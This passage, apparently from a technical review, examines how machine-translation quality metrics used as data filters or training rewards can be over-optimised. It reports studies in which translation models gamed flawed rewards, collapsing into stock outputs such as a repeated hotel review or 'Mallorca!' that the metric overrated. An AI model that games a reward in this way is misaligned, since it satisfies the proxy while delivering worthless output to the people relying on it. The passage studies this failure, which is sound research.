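The random error $e$ has disappeared because it averages zero for every output. It still adds variance to an update estimated from samples, but Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Training in Imagination* that this extra variance shrinks as the number of samples grows. They also show that averaging does not remove the bias term. With more samples, the updates follow the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[q]+\mathbb{E}[b]$ more closely, including the part that comes from the metric's systematic error.

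The cancellation depends on the errors being independent. Near-identical translations probably share most of their error, so eight of them may be little better than one, and a second pass over a fixed set of labelled pairs repeats every wrong label. The proof also assumes unmodified rewards. GRPO's division makes each advantage depend on the errors of the whole group, so the result does not apply exactly.

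For GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for the probability $p$ of a bad output:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,\qquad J=1-\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}-\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the reward, $\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}$ is the share of bad outputs that the checker accepts and $\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}$ is the share of good outputs that it rejects. The sign of $J$ determines whether the share of bad outputs shrinks or grows. A checker that misjudges 30 per cent of good outputs and 30 per cent of bad ones has a $J$ of 0.4, so bad outputs still die out. When half the outputs are bad, their share falls at 40 per cent of the speed that a perfect checker would give.

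The delay is worse when few errors remain. With a perfect checker, $p$ eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, so halving the remaining errors takes about 0.4 times as long as all the training so far. If the checker rejects some good outputs, $p$ falls only as $1/t$, and halving them takes as long as all the training so far. A strong translation model already makes few errors, so it starts in this slow phase. The equation also assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any bad output. Systematic error violates this assumption, and Gupta and Joshi know of no comparable theory for errors that a model can exploit.

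Labelled pairs behave similarly. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random. When the model favours neither translation, a wrong label changes the model as much as a right one but in the opposite direction, so the average update is $1-2\varepsilon$ times what clean labels would give. By the formula for random pairs, that factor is 0.71 at $r=0.9$, 0.33 at 0.5 and 0.19 at 0.3. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a relative of CPO, compares the model's probabilities with those of a fixed starting model. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects the DPO loss by subtracting the expected effect of the wrong labels and dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$.

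The correction restores the right average but adds variance proportional to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. This factor is 0.14 when 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, 2 when a third are wrong and 6 when 40 per cent are wrong, and it goes to infinity as the share approaches one half.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a tolerance result for a family of methods that includes DPO. If the preference data fall into two well-separated clusters, the trained model orders new pairs almost perfectly as long as

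$$\varepsilon\le\frac12-\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. Going from 1,000 pairs to 100,000 shrinks the margin below one half about eightfold. So the theory allows very noisy labels if there are enough of them and the right answers are easy to tell apart. Good translations of the same sentence are not easy to tell apart, and the proof concerns preferences between single tokens, not whole sentences.

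Im and Li also study a second kind of noise, in which a wrong label becomes more likely as the true difference between the two outputs shrinks. Metric errors are closer to this kind. In the normal model above, the formula for the probability of a wrong label at a metric gap of $d$ also holds for a human gap of $d$, so close pairs are mislabeled more often than distant ones.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this kind of noise with 300,000 comparisons, of which 33.6 per cent were mislabelled, about what the normal model predicts at $r=0.5$. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, but with a slightly looser fit. The researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise.

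None of this helps when the errors are all in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on consistently shifted human judgements will probably learn the shift, and cites evidence that larger datasets do not reliably prevent a model from amplifying bias. Neural metrics also learn from human ratings, so if tired annotators tend to forgive fluent mistranslations, the metric may reward those mistranslations. More ratings collected under the same conditions would reinforce the error.

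### Why stricter selection can backfire

Filtering is the simplest example. Suppose that 1 per cent of a collection consists of misaligned pairs of one kind, such as source sentences paired with untranslated copies of themselves, and that the metric scores all of them near the top. These pairs make up 2 per cent of the training data if the developer keeps the best half of the collection, 10 per cent if they keep the best tenth, and half if they keep the best fiftieth. Doubling the collection also doubles the number of bad pairs, so these shares stay the same.

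Choosing the best of several candidates causes harm in the same way, but it also has a benefit. If the metric's error is purely random, the translation with the highest metric score has an expected quality of $r$ times that score, with both measured in standard deviations. The metric overrates this translation, but choosing from a larger pool still gives a better translation on average.

Now suppose each candidate has a 1 per cent chance of being a flawed output whose quality is 5 standard deviations below average, and the metric always ranks such outputs first. For the remaining candidates, $r$ is 0.5.

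| Candidates | Chance that the winner is flawed | Winner's expected quality, random error only | Winner's expected quality, with flawed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| 32 | 28% | 1.03 | −0.62 |

Choosing by the metric does more good than harm with up to about five candidates. With 16 the benefit is gone, and with 32 a random choice would be better. The chosen translation's metric score keeps rising throughout the table as the number of candidates grows.

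Researchers call this pattern over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it for general language models, using one reward model as the training reward and another, called the gold model, as a stand-in for human judgement. The paper measures how far training has moved the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the trained model's outputs, where $\pi_0$ is the initial model. With $d$ now standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward under reinforcement learning follows

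$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the size of the reward model and its data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The whole gain is gone at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. A penalty on the KL divergence did not measurably improve the gold reward that the model reached at a given distance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from labelled pairs, with GPT-4 as the judge. These methods never score the model's new outputs during training, so over-optimisation doesn't require such scoring.

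In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when a penalty on KL divergence is enough to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the reward as true utility plus error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare only slowly, a model can get an enormous average reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in utility.

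If one output in 100,000 has an error of at least 1,000, raising the share of such outputs to one in 1,000 adds at least about 1 to the average reward, with a KL divergence below 0.005. If the error is instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, such outputs are so rare that raising their share to one in 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 500. If the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes utility grow without bound.

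Neither result applies directly to translation. Most metrics, including MetricX, have a bounded scale, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe. But the good outcome requires the metric's error to be independent of translation quality, which is impossible on a bounded scale because the metric cannot overrate a perfect translation or underrate a worthless one. Translation quality also has a ceiling, and once a model gets near it, further gains in the metric can come only from error.

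Kwa and colleagues show that even a slight dependence between error and quality can cause over-optimisation. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution and the error averages zero at every level of quality, but its standard deviation is 2 for outputs of middling quality and zero for all others. As the selection threshold rises, the selected outputs come almost entirely from the middling group. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this sort causes over-optimisation in practice, since the reward models they examined appeared to have light tails.

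### A rare flaw that grows

A metric that selects training examples from a fixed set does so only once. When the metric instead scores a model's outputs during training, each update makes the outputs it overrates more common, and the next update starts from the changed model.

| Output | Human score | Metric score | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful translation | 0.90 | 0.85 | 30% |
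| Rough translation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 69.9% |
| Stock sentence | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.1% |

Suppose each update multiplies the probability of output $y$ by $2^{10\,m(y)}$, where $m(y)$ is its metric score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If one output scores 0.1 higher than another, the update doubles its probability relative to the other. For one particular strength of the KL penalty, this update is the best trade-off between a higher metric score and a small KL divergence from the model before the update.

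| Updates | Probability of stock sentence | Average human score | Average metric score | Correlation of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.87 | 0.85 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.81 | 0.86 | −0.98 |
| 8 | 46% | 0.49 | 0.90 | −1.00 |
| 12 | 93% | 0.06 | 0.94 | −1.00 |

For the first three updates, the careful translation replaces the rough one, and the human score rises along with the metric score. But the odds of the model producing the stock sentence rather than the careful translation double with each update, and after the third update the stock sentence is common enough to lower the average human score. The metric score never falls. A developer who compared the metric with human scores on this model's outputs before training would have found a correlation of 0.97.

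If the metric gave the stock sentence 0.80 instead of 0.95, the score would still be far too high. But the stock sentence's share would never exceed 0.2 per cent and would then fall towards zero, because the careful translation scores 0.85. A flawed output takes over when it outscores the best alternatives the model can produce.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) concludes from experiments with faulty verifiers that the damage depends mainly on how often the model shows the overrated behaviour at the start and how well that behaviour matches the true reward. A verifier with fewer wrong acceptances at the start could still produce a worse model. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that over-rewarding was more harmful than under-rewarding at equal noise levels. In the toy case, if a metric underrated one good translation, the model could still move to other good ones.

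The calculation uses exact probabilities, so it has no gradient noise and every run would collapse at the same step, whatever the seed. Real training has to sample the flawed output before it can reinforce it. If the stock sentence has a probability of 0.1 per cent, a group of eight samples contains it 0.8 per cent of the time. Training may never sample it for a given source, which protects the model if the sentence scores highly for that source alone. But if it scores highly for any source, about eight in a thousand groups will contain it, and reinforcing it for one source probably makes it likelier for the others, because all sources share the same parameters.

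When the growth begins then depends on chance. If several runs are stopped at the same step, some may have collapsed while others look healthy, so a systematic error can appear as run-to-run variance. Gupta and Joshi describe one mathematics experiment with a language-model judge in which five of ten seeds collapsed.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on the breakdown in the last column of the table. They call a reward an $r$-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is $r>0$ on the behaviour of a base policy, here the translation model before training. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In the notation used here, they prove that

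$$\frac{\Delta q}{\sigma_q}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta m}{\sigma_m}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]-1$$

where $\Delta q$ and $\Delta m$ are the changes in average quality and average metric score, $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_m$ are the standard deviations of the two scores under the base model $\pi_0$, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved.

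In the toy case, $\chi^2$ is 2.7 after three updates. The inequality guarantees a quality gain of at least 0.16, and the actual gain is 0.18. After twelve updates $\chi^2$ is 867, because the stock sentence is over 900 times as probable as it was at the start. The inequality now allows a loss of up to 0.64, and the actual loss is 0.63. KL divergence grows much less over the same updates, from 1.2 to 6.3, which illustrates why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer a penalty based on $\chi^2$.

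The inequality supports part of the warning by Ramos and colleagues. If $r$ were 0.5 instead of 0.97, the same metric gain and $\chi^2$ after three updates would guarantee an improvement of 0.16 standard deviations instead of 1.16. A metric that agrees better with people therefore lets a developer train further before the inequality stops guaranteeing an improvement. But the $r$ in the inequality comes from the base model's own translations of the training sources, whereas WMT's published correlations come from other systems' translations of other texts.

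## Does selecting training sentences with a weaker metric destabilise training?

Ramos and colleagues show that a poor filter can badly damage a translation model. They provide much less evidence that it makes training unstable, because they report scores only for finished models.

### The filtering experiment

Ramos and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large, a general-purpose language model, to translate from English into German and French. The German data, from WMT16, had 4.5 million sentence pairs, and the French data, from WMT15, had more than 40 million. They ranked the pairs by COMET-QE score and fine-tuned models on subsets that grew in steps of 100,000. Scores peaked at 500,000 pairs for German and 300,000 for French, about 11 per cent of the German data and less than 1 per cent of the French.

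For comparison, they trained models on the full collection, on a random subset, and on subsets selected with MUSE and XLM-R. MUSE places the word vectors of two languages in a shared space, and XLM-R is a language model for many languages. As filters, both keep pairs whose two sides have similar vectors, and neither has learned from human ratings. These are the scores after likelihood training:

| Training data | German BLEU | German COMET | German BLEURT | French BLEU | French COMET | French BLEURT |
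|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 35.04 | 84.4 | 74.7 | 31.49 | 78.6 | 66.2 |
| Random subset | 34.43 | 83.9 | 74.3 | 31.27 | 80.0 | 65.2 |
| XLM-R subset | 33.24 | 84.8 | 72.6 | 25.04 | 77.4 | 57.1 |
| MUSE subset | 35.10 | 85.1 | 74.3 | 35.49 | 80.1 | 67.5 |
| COMET-QE subset | 35.45 | 85.5 | 75.9 | 35.62 | 80.5 | 68.1 |

Filtering with XLM-R lowered the French model's score by more than 6 BLEU points compared with no filtering. The lack of human ratings is unlikely to explain this, because MUSE also lacks them and came within 0.13 BLEU of COMET-QE, beating XLM-R by more than 10 points. A likelier explanation is that MUSE is designed to place words near their translations, while XLM-R's training task, filling in missing words, does not require a sentence and its translation to have similar vectors.

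Ramos and colleagues do not measure how well any of the filters agrees with human judgement or count the misaligned pairs in the subsets. Their experiment shows that the choice of filter matters a great deal, but it does not show that agreement with human judgement is the reason.

On German, XLM-R filtering lowered BLEU by 1.8 points and BLEURT by 2.1, but raised COMET by 0.4. It also raised COMET-QE from 39.5 to 41.8, almost as high as the 42.0 of the model trained on sentences selected with COMET-QE. A developer who looked only at the COMET family would therefore have concluded that XLM-R was a good filter.

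Using COMET-QE both to filter the data and to evaluate the results weakens the comparison but does not invalidate it. The COMET-QE subset also scores highest on BLEU and BLEURT, which were not used for filtering. Its lead over MUSE is 0.35 BLEU and 1.6 BLEURT on German, and 0.13 and 0.6 on French. But the researchers tuned the subset size only for COMET-QE and do not give the sizes of the other subsets. With one result per setting, the smaller gaps could also be due to chance.

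The random French subset should contain about the same share of misaligned pairs as the full collection, yet the model trained on it scored 1.4 points higher on COMET and 7.5 points higher on COMET-QE than the one trained on everything. Training on the COMET-QE subset raised the scores by 1.9 and 8.2 points, so most of that improvement may not come from cleaner data. The COMET-QE subset's gain of 4 BLEU points is better evidence for filtering, because the random subset did not reproduce it.

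### Reinforcement learning on the same subsets

Ramos and colleagues then continued training with PPO, using BLEU, COMET and COMET-QE in turn as the reward. The ranges below cover the three rewards.

| Data for likelihood training | Data for reinforcement learning | German BLEU, before → after | French BLEU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 35.04 → 34.21–35.05 | 31.49 → 35.47–35.50 |
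| Random | Random | 34.43 → 34.49–34.96 | 31.27 → 32.10–34.15 |
| XLM-R | XLM-R | 33.24 → 33.21–33.60 | 25.04 → 24.67–25.78 |
| MUSE | MUSE | 35.10 → 35.03–35.34 | 35.49 → 35.55–36.00 |
| Full | COMET-QE | 35.04 → 35.37–35.58 | 31.49 → 35.67–35.98 |
| COMET-QE | COMET-QE | 35.45 → 35.55–35.96 | 35.62 → 36.25–36.62 |

The best models used the COMET-QE subset in both stages. But reinforcement learning on the full French collection added about 4 BLEU points, and the final scores under the three rewards were within 0.03 points of one another. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unfiltered data makes reinforcement learning unstable. The XLM-R model's low starting score barely changed under any reward, so its training may have been stable even though it translated badly.

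Misaligned pairs can also do less harm during reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own translations and the human translation matters only if the reward uses it as a reference. COMET-QE does not use references. Even so, with COMET-QE as the reward, the German model that started from the full collection ended at 34.21 BLEU after reinforcement learning on the full collection and at 35.48 on the filtered subset. Bad references cannot have caused that difference directly. The filter may have selected source sentences that were cleaner or easier to translate, or the two runs may have differed by chance.

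Ramos and colleagues do not measure instability directly in the paper or its appendix. They report no repeated runs with different seeds, no training curves and no gradient variance. They plot the scores of finished models against the size of the subset. In the appendix, they count hallucinations, which are translations that are detached from the source or repeat themselves, but only for models trained on the COMET-QE subset, so there is no count for a weaker filter. They also used early stopping in likelihood training, which would hide a peak in performance followed by a decline.

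### What bad pairs teach a model

In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) tested the effect of adding bad sentence pairs to a clean German–English training corpus of about 83 million words per language. They imitated misalignment by shuffling the sentences on one side of the added pairs, and untranslated text by using a copy of each German sentence as its English translation. The table gives the BLEU scores of the resulting models.

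| Bad pairs added, relative to the clean corpus | Misaligned | Untranslated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| 5% | 26.5 | 17.6 |
| 10% | 26.5 | 11.2 |
| 20% | 26.3 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 26.1 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 25.3 | 3.2 |

Misaligned pairs lowered the model's score by only 1.9 points, even when they made up half of the training pairs. Untranslated pairs lowered it by five times as much when they amounted to 5 per cent of the clean corpus. When they amounted to 20 per cent, 60 per cent of the model's outputs were exact copies of the German source.

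The likely reason is that shuffled pairs introduce random errors, while untranslated pairs introduce a systematic one. A shuffled English sentence has no regular connection with its German partner, so the effects of the wrong pairs on the model mostly cancel out. Copying is a simple rule that fits every untranslated pair, and the model can apply it to any new sentence.

Khayrallah and Koehn also plotted BLEU on held-out text during training. When the data included untranslated pairs, the score rose and then fell as the model overfitted to copying. This is direct evidence that bad training pairs can make the score peak and then decline, although these were untranslated rather than misaligned in the usual sense.

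The researchers sampled 200 pairs from the raw ParaCrawl corpus, a collection of text from multilingual websites, and judged 41 per cent misaligned and 4 per cent untranslated. Adding an amount of this corpus equal to their clean data lowered BLEU by 9.9 points. Judging by the controlled experiment, the untranslated pairs alone could account for almost all of that loss, even though misaligned pairs were ten times as common. Another 10 per cent of the pairs had German on both sides, which probably did similar damage.

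These models were recurrent networks, an older design than the Transformers that later work uses. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) trained a small Transformer on 160,000 German–English pairs. They added 21,000 invalid pairs, about 12 per cent of the total, in four patterns. With each pattern, BLEU on the ordinary test set stayed within 0.4 points of the clean model's 33.65.

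The damage appeared in a test on 21 other source sentences from the collection that supplied the invalid pairs. The model trained on clean data hallucinated on none of them.

| Pattern of the invalid pairs | Result on the 21 sentences |
|---|---|
| Each source and each target appears once | 7 hallucinations |
| 21 targets, each paired with 1,000 different sources | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them word-for-word copies of a training sentence |
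| 21 sources, each paired with 1,000 different targets | 16 outputs that repeat the same phrases |

In the row with 21 repeated targets, the model had not been trained on the test sources. It had learned a few stock sentences and produced them where it was uncertain. In the row with 21 repeated sources, the test sentences were those same sources, so the model had been trained on a thousand wrong translations of each. The fourth pattern repeated 21 fixed pairs, which the model memorised. The three counts of bad outputs were lower from English to German, at 3, 2 and 10.

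Such sentences can spread if the model's translations are then used as training data. Raunak and colleagues had their models retranslate the clean training sources and used a program to estimate the number of hallucinations. The program flagged 120 from the model trained on clean data and 688 from the model trained with repeated targets. The estimate is rough because the program looks for badly matched translations that recur across sources or contain loops, and it missed many of the loops.

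This suggests that bad filtering could contribute to later collapse even if the problem doesn't show up in the final scores of a likelihood-trained model. A filter that keeps many pairs with the same target sentence but different sources could make that sentence more probable before reinforcement learning starts. If the reward metric then scores the sentence too highly, training will sample it sooner and reinforce it. None of these studies tested the whole sequence.

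### Detecting noise and judging quality

A metric that agrees well with human judgments of translations may not be good at spotting the most harmful training pairs. *There's no Data Like Better Data* (Peter, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of filter. Bicleaner AI is a classifier that predicts whether one sentence is a translation of another. CometKiwi and the researchers' own BLEURT-QE are QE metrics, and BLEURT-QE learned from human ratings of machine translations. The researchers kept half of each collection and trained a 551-million-parameter model from scratch. The table shows COMET-22 scores on the WMT23 test sets for translation out of English.

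| Filter | German | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 80.8 | 80.7 | 79.3 |
| None | 81.8 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Bicleaner AI | 82.2 | 83.2 | 80.3 |
| CometKiwi | 82.9 | 83.7 | 82.5 |
| BLEURT-QE | 83.5 | 84.0 | 82.2 |

The QE metrics also did best for translation into English, and the trends were similar when measured with BLEU, chrF and BLEURT. But on technical talks, filtering helped little or not at all in most translation directions.

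Small differences in agreement with human scores did not predict which QE metric would be the better filter. On English–German, CometKiwi had a Pearson correlation of 0.43 with human scores and BLEURT-QE had 0.38, while Kendall's tau was 0.29 for both. Yet the half of the training sentences selected with BLEURT-QE produced the better model. This is weak evidence, because the two metrics are so similar.

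All the data in this experiment had already had some cleaning, and Bicleaner itself had helped to clean ParaCrawl, a large part of the German collection. To test the filters on dirtier data, Peter and colleagues mixed good English–German pairs with equal numbers of artificial bad ones and kept the better-scoring half. A perfect filter would keep none of the bad pairs, and random selection would keep about half of them.

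| Bad pairs | Kept by BLEURT-QE | Kept by Bicleaner AI |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| Wrong language | 43.8% | 0% |
| Untranslated, copy on the source side | 47.6% | 0% |
| Untranslated, copy on the target side | 63.8% | 0% |
| Translation contains extra text | 35.2% | 13.9% |
| Translation leaves text out | 13.4% | 7.5% |

BLEURT-QE removed most misaligned pairs, but it preferred pairs whose target side was a copy of the source to real translations. Such copies were by far the most harmful pairs in Khayrallah and Koehn's experiments. Peter and colleagues blame the multilingual model inside the metric, which can process many languages but cannot tell them apart. The human ratings used to train the metric probably did not help either, because translation systems rarely output the source text unchanged, so the ratings would have included few low-rated copies. The weakness may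 not be confined to metrics from 2023, since the Korean output that MetricX scored as a nearly perfect Chinese translation dates from 2026.

Peter and colleagues read through German–English pairs on which the filters disagreed and found cases where the QE metric worked better. For example, Bicleaner kept a pair that matched "Flights from Tallinn to Stockholm" with a German sentence about flights from Tallinn to Friedrichshafen, while BLEURT-QE discarded it. BLEURT-QE also discarded many Bible verses, probably because of their archaic language. The researchers recommend using a conventional noise filter on raw web data, then a QE metric to choose among the remaining pairs. Applying both filters to the already cleaned data at their existing thresholds left only about a third of it and produced slightly worse models than BLEURT-QE alone.

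This division of labour makes MUSE's good result less surprising. Ramos and colleagues' French collection was large and noisy, so a program that recognised matching sentences may have been nearly as useful as one that graded them. The best entries in WMT's filtering competitions from 2018 to 2020 also concentrated on noise. According to Peter and colleagues, they relied on translation model probabilities, sentence vectors shared across languages, pre-trained multilingual models and an earlier version of Bicleaner.

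The French data probably contained few bad sentence pairs that COMET-QE scored near the top. Such strict selection would have concentrated those pairs in the training set, yet the resulting model did well.

### Training on selected outputs

When a metric selects among a model's own translations, there are no web pages to misalign, but a flawed translation can still win. Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, tested this kind of selection with a pool of 256 candidates per source sentence. In QE fine-tuning, the model learns from the candidate that scores highest on a QE version of MetricX. The other method borrows its selection rule from minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which uses every candidate in turn as the reference for the others. With a reference-based metric $u$, candidate $y_i$ gets the average score

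$$s_i=\frac{u(y_i,y_1)+u(y_i,y_2)+\dots+u(y_i,y_{256})}{256}$$

and the model learns from the candidate with the highest $s_i$. Here $u$ was BLEURT. To separate the effect of the metric from the effect of extra training, the researchers also fine-tuned on ordinary outputs from beam search, a standard procedure for finding a translation that the model considers probable. The scores below are for English–German. The human score is the average number of MQM penalty points, so lower is better, and nine professional translators supplied the ratings.

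| Model | COMET-20 | Human error score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.79 | 1.422 |
| Base, then its own beam-search outputs | 57.08 | – |
| Base, then its own QE-selected outputs | 59.63 | – |
| Base, then human references | 60.95 | 1.183 |
| References, then its own beam-search outputs | 60.06 | – |
| References, then its own QE-selected outputs | 61.11 | 1.099 |
| References, then QE-selected outputs of PaLM-2 | 62.35 | 1.085 |

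Training on selected outputs improved the model, while training on unselected outputs made it worse both times, so the improvement came from selection by the metric. The human ratings matter because a model trained on outputs that MetricX scores highly may score well on related metrics without translating better, a risk that Finkelstein and colleagues point out.

If 1 per cent of the model's translations were flawed and the metric always ranked those first, a flawed translation would win 92 per cent of the time with 256 candidates. The human ratings rule out a rate close to that for this metric and this model. The sampling method probably helped, since it excluded any next word to which the model gave a probability below 2 per cent, which removed many of the stranger translations.

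A metric's agreement with human judges is again a poor guide to how well it selects training data. On English–German, BLEURT and the QE version of MetricX ranked systems with the same accuracy, 76.9 per cent, and single translations with similar accuracy, 57.5 and 59.1 per cent. When the base model was trained on its own translations of the smaller set of sources, QE selection scored 1.6 COMET-20 points higher than MBR selection. When it was trained on translations from PaLM-2, a stronger model, MBR selection scored 1.2 points higher. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that the weaker model's translations were too poor to serve as references for one another, so the quality of the candidate pool mattered as well as the metric.

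They also contrast their method with MRT, which they say gave Shen and colleagues modest gains but made training unstable and computationally demanding. Their own training examples stay fixed while the model changes, which removes one source of instability. But their scores could not have shown a decline late in training, because they kept the checkpoint with the best BLEURT score on development data, as Peter and colleagues also did. In English–Japanese, fine-tuning on beam-search outputs never raised that score above the base model's, so they kept the base model. The results table therefore lists a change of 0.00, although they write that this fine-tuning degraded performance.

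## What happens when the metric is the reward?

Using quality metrics as rewards has ruined some translation models and barely changed others. In the broadest comparison, Yan and colleagues used minimum risk training (MRT) to fine-tune Transformers on seven metrics (counting two versions of UniTE separately) in six translation directions. They first trained each model on reference translations, then fine-tuned it on a single metric, using beam search to generate 12 candidates per source sentence. They kept the checkpoint that scored highest on that metric.

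The table shows the results for English–German as changes from the model before MRT. Some falls exceed 100 per cent because COMET scores can be negative.

| Reward | Change in the reward metric | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET | Steps to the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% | 100 |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −80% | −574% | 1,950 |
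| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | +15% | −435% | 5,750 |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +1.7% | +13% | 550 |
| UniTE, reference only | +19% | −32% | −0.4% | +2.7% | 400 |
| UniTE, source and reference | +22% | −39% | −2.4% | −4.3% | 600 |

The zeros in BLEU's row mean only that MRT never improved on the starting model, so the researchers kept that model. They had already chosen it for its high BLEU score on held-out text. The same happened in English–Chinese. In the other four directions, BLEU peaked within 200 steps and gained less than 1 per cent. BLEU looks like the steadiest reward in these results, but they don't show what would happen in a long training run with it.

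### One hotel review for a third of the test set

The sentence that the BLEURT-trained model produced 689 times had a near twin, different in one capital letter, that it produced another 386 times. The two account for 36 per cent of the 3,003 test sentences. To measure the loss of variety, Yan and colleagues calculated the entropy of the outputs,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the test set that received output $i$. The human references have an entropy of 11.55, the value for 3,003 sentences that are all different. The model's outputs have an entropy of 6.58, which is what 96 equally common sentences would give.

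The text praises the hotel's location and staff twice, and it contains "hilfehilfsbereit", which is not a German word. BLEURT still scored it 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against a wish for sunshine. Real translations from the German models of Ramos and colleagues averaged about 0.75 on BLEURT, though on a different test set. If the hotel text scores above 0.8 against almost any reference, few real translations can match that score.

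The damage came late in the run. Stopping early would have produced a model that scored higher than the original on most neural metrics (BLEURT, COMET and UniTE), though somewhat lower on BLEU and BERTScore. BLEURT peaked only after 5,750 steps, when the output was already useless, so choosing the checkpoint by BLEURT would have meant choosing a collapsed model.

BLEURT behaved quite differently when the models translated into English:

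| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | Steps to the highest BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% | 5,750 |
| English–Chinese | +29.0% | −97% | −349% | 3,500 |
| English–Finnish | +2.2% | −51% | −8% | 1,400 |
| German–English | +0.4% | −1% | +3% | 100 |
| Chinese–English | +1.7% | −7% | +12% | 550 |
| Finnish–English | +0.3% | −4% | +1% | 250 |

In the three directions into English, BLEURT and COMET rose together, and BLEURT soon levelled off. Training apparently never produced an English text that BLEURT overrated as badly as the German hotel review. English–Finnish falls between the two extremes, as the model's BLEU score fell by half but its COMET score fell by only 8 per cent.

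### Where the stock sentences come from

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel text partly to the training data. The WMT14 German-English collection contains many similar hotel reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable." A model trained on hundreds of these can easily produce one for an unrelated source, and MRT can then reinforce it. BLEURT's training data also comes from translation corpora, with a large amount of artificial data added. The researchers suspect this is why BLEURT overrates such text.

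The explanation fits what Raunak and colleagues found about repeated target sentences, but the evidence is circumstantial because nobody retrained the model without the reviews. The invented word also suggests that the model did not simply copy a review. More likely, the model started from a familiar pattern, which MRT reshaped to score higher on BLEURT.

Repeated text cannot fully explain the collapse either. The German–English model did not collapse under BLEURT, although it trained on the same collection, which also has hotel reviews on its English side. The English–Chinese model did collapse, even though it trained on a different collection. A weakness of BLEURT outside English may make collapse possible, and repeated sentences may then determine which text takes over. BLEURT may have had less human-rated text to learn from in other languages, but the experiments do not test this guess.

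The other cause Yan and colleagues propose is how a metric computes its score, and their example is BARTScore. For translation out of English, they used the probability that a multilingual language model assigns to the translation, given the source. For translation into English, they combined the probability of the translation given the reference with the probability of the reference given the translation. In both cases, text that is easy to predict has an advantage.

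Repetition is very easy to predict. Suppose the score is the average log-probability per word, and a sound 20-word translation has a probability of 0.3 for each word. Its score is $\ln 0.3$, or −1.20. Now take an output that repeats one word 20 times. If the word has a probability of only 0.001 at first but 0.99 at each repetition, the score is

$$\frac{\ln 0.001+19\ln 0.99}{20}\approx-0.35$$

which is much better, since 0 is the maximum. The German–English model trained on BARTScore found an output of this kind. Its two most common translations, which it produced 141 and 137 times, consisted of the word "Mallorca!" over and over.

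Reversing the direction of prediction did not help. A model rewarded only for the probability of the reference given the translation learned to add a fixed piece of text after a correct translation. That score measures how well the output predicts the reference, so adding meaningless text after a correct translation lowers it only slightly.

Training with BARTScore as the reward cut BLEU by at least 98 per cent in five of the six directions. In the sixth, Finnish–English, BLEU fell by 8 per cent, and the researchers do not explain the difference. Every other metric also fell in that direction, so BARTScore was a poor reward even where it did not cause a collapse.

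### When BLEU falls without a collapse

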